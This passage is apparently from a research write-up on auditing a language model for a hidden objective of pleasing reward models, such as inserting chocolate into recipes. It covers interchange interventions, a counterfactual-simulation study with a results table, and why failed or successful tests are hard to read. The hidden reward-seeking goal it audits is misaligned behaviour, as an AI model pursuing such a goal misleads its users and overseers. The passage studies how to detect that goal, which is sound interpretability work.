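The behavioural test can show that the model responds to news about reward models, but the swap could also show whether one internal variable is behind many behaviours. Researchers could use DAS to learn a subspace for R from requests about programming, films and chemistry, then test it on poems and recipes. The subspace should work there too if the behaviours share a single aim, but there is no reason to expect this if they are separate habits.

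### Whether a known mechanism predicts new behaviour

Such a variable would be most useful to auditors if it helped them predict what a model will do in situations they haven't tested. Huang and colleagues provide evidence on the simpler question of whether a known mechanism helps predict when a model's answers are correct. They used five tasks, including the price comparisons from the Alpaca study, and mainly studied Llama 3 8B.

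Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a high-level model and a subspace that DAS has found for one of its variables. To judge the language model's answer to a new prompt, the researchers copy the variable's value from that prompt into several other prompts that the language model is known to answer correctly. They then check whether the outputs change as the high-level model predicts. If nine of ten outputs do, the language model probably used its usual mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer is probably right. If only four do, its answer is less likely to be right.

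The table compares methods on the price task. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Prompts in another currency |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |
| Classifier trained on the last token's hidden state | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |

The classifier was the best of the three on familiar prompts but did little better than guessing when a lira sign replaced the dollar sign. Counterfactual simulation's performance fell much less. The method ranked first in eight of ten such changed conditions, which also included typing errors, other languages and distracting text, and it raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

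The advantage depended on how much the researchers knew about the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects, they knew little beyond the format, and on familiar prompts the model's own confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA, meaning a strong causal effect, but still predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

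This supports testing a suspected goal internally as well as through behaviour, but only by analogy. Huang and colleagues used high-level models that earlier studies had already verified, and they could compare every prediction with a correct answer. An auditor has only a suspected goal, with no known correct answers for comparison. The auditor could still use the variable R to predict which new requests will trigger odd behaviour, then check those predictions against what the model does.

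### Reading the result of a test on a goal

Failed tests would be hard to interpret. In the chocolate experiment, a swap in the wrong layer or subspace will change nothing, which is also what the habit model predicts for a correct swap. If the two source articles appear equally often, a swap that changes nothing has an IIA of 50% for the aim and 100% for the habit. Researchers would therefore have to show that their mapping works before they could count a failure against the aim. They could test it by running the same procedure on a model deliberately built to use R.

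The objective may also have no single location. The model might use separate computations for recipes, poems and code to work out what reward models score highly, or spread the information over many tokens. Marks and colleagues' definition does not require a model to represent an objective internally, so a model could have the objective even if every interchange intervention failed.

A successful swap would be evidence for the aim, subject to the usual risk of a false positive, but other goals could pass the same test. The variable might stand for what human raters like, what the developers want, or what the fictional Oxford study says. Each of these agrees with R on the prompts above, because an article about corrected reward models would probably change them all. Researchers could tell them apart with more source prompts, such as an article in which human raters still love chocolate but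 reward models do not. But they would have to think of each alternative first, and the model could also have other objectives that these prompts don't elicit.
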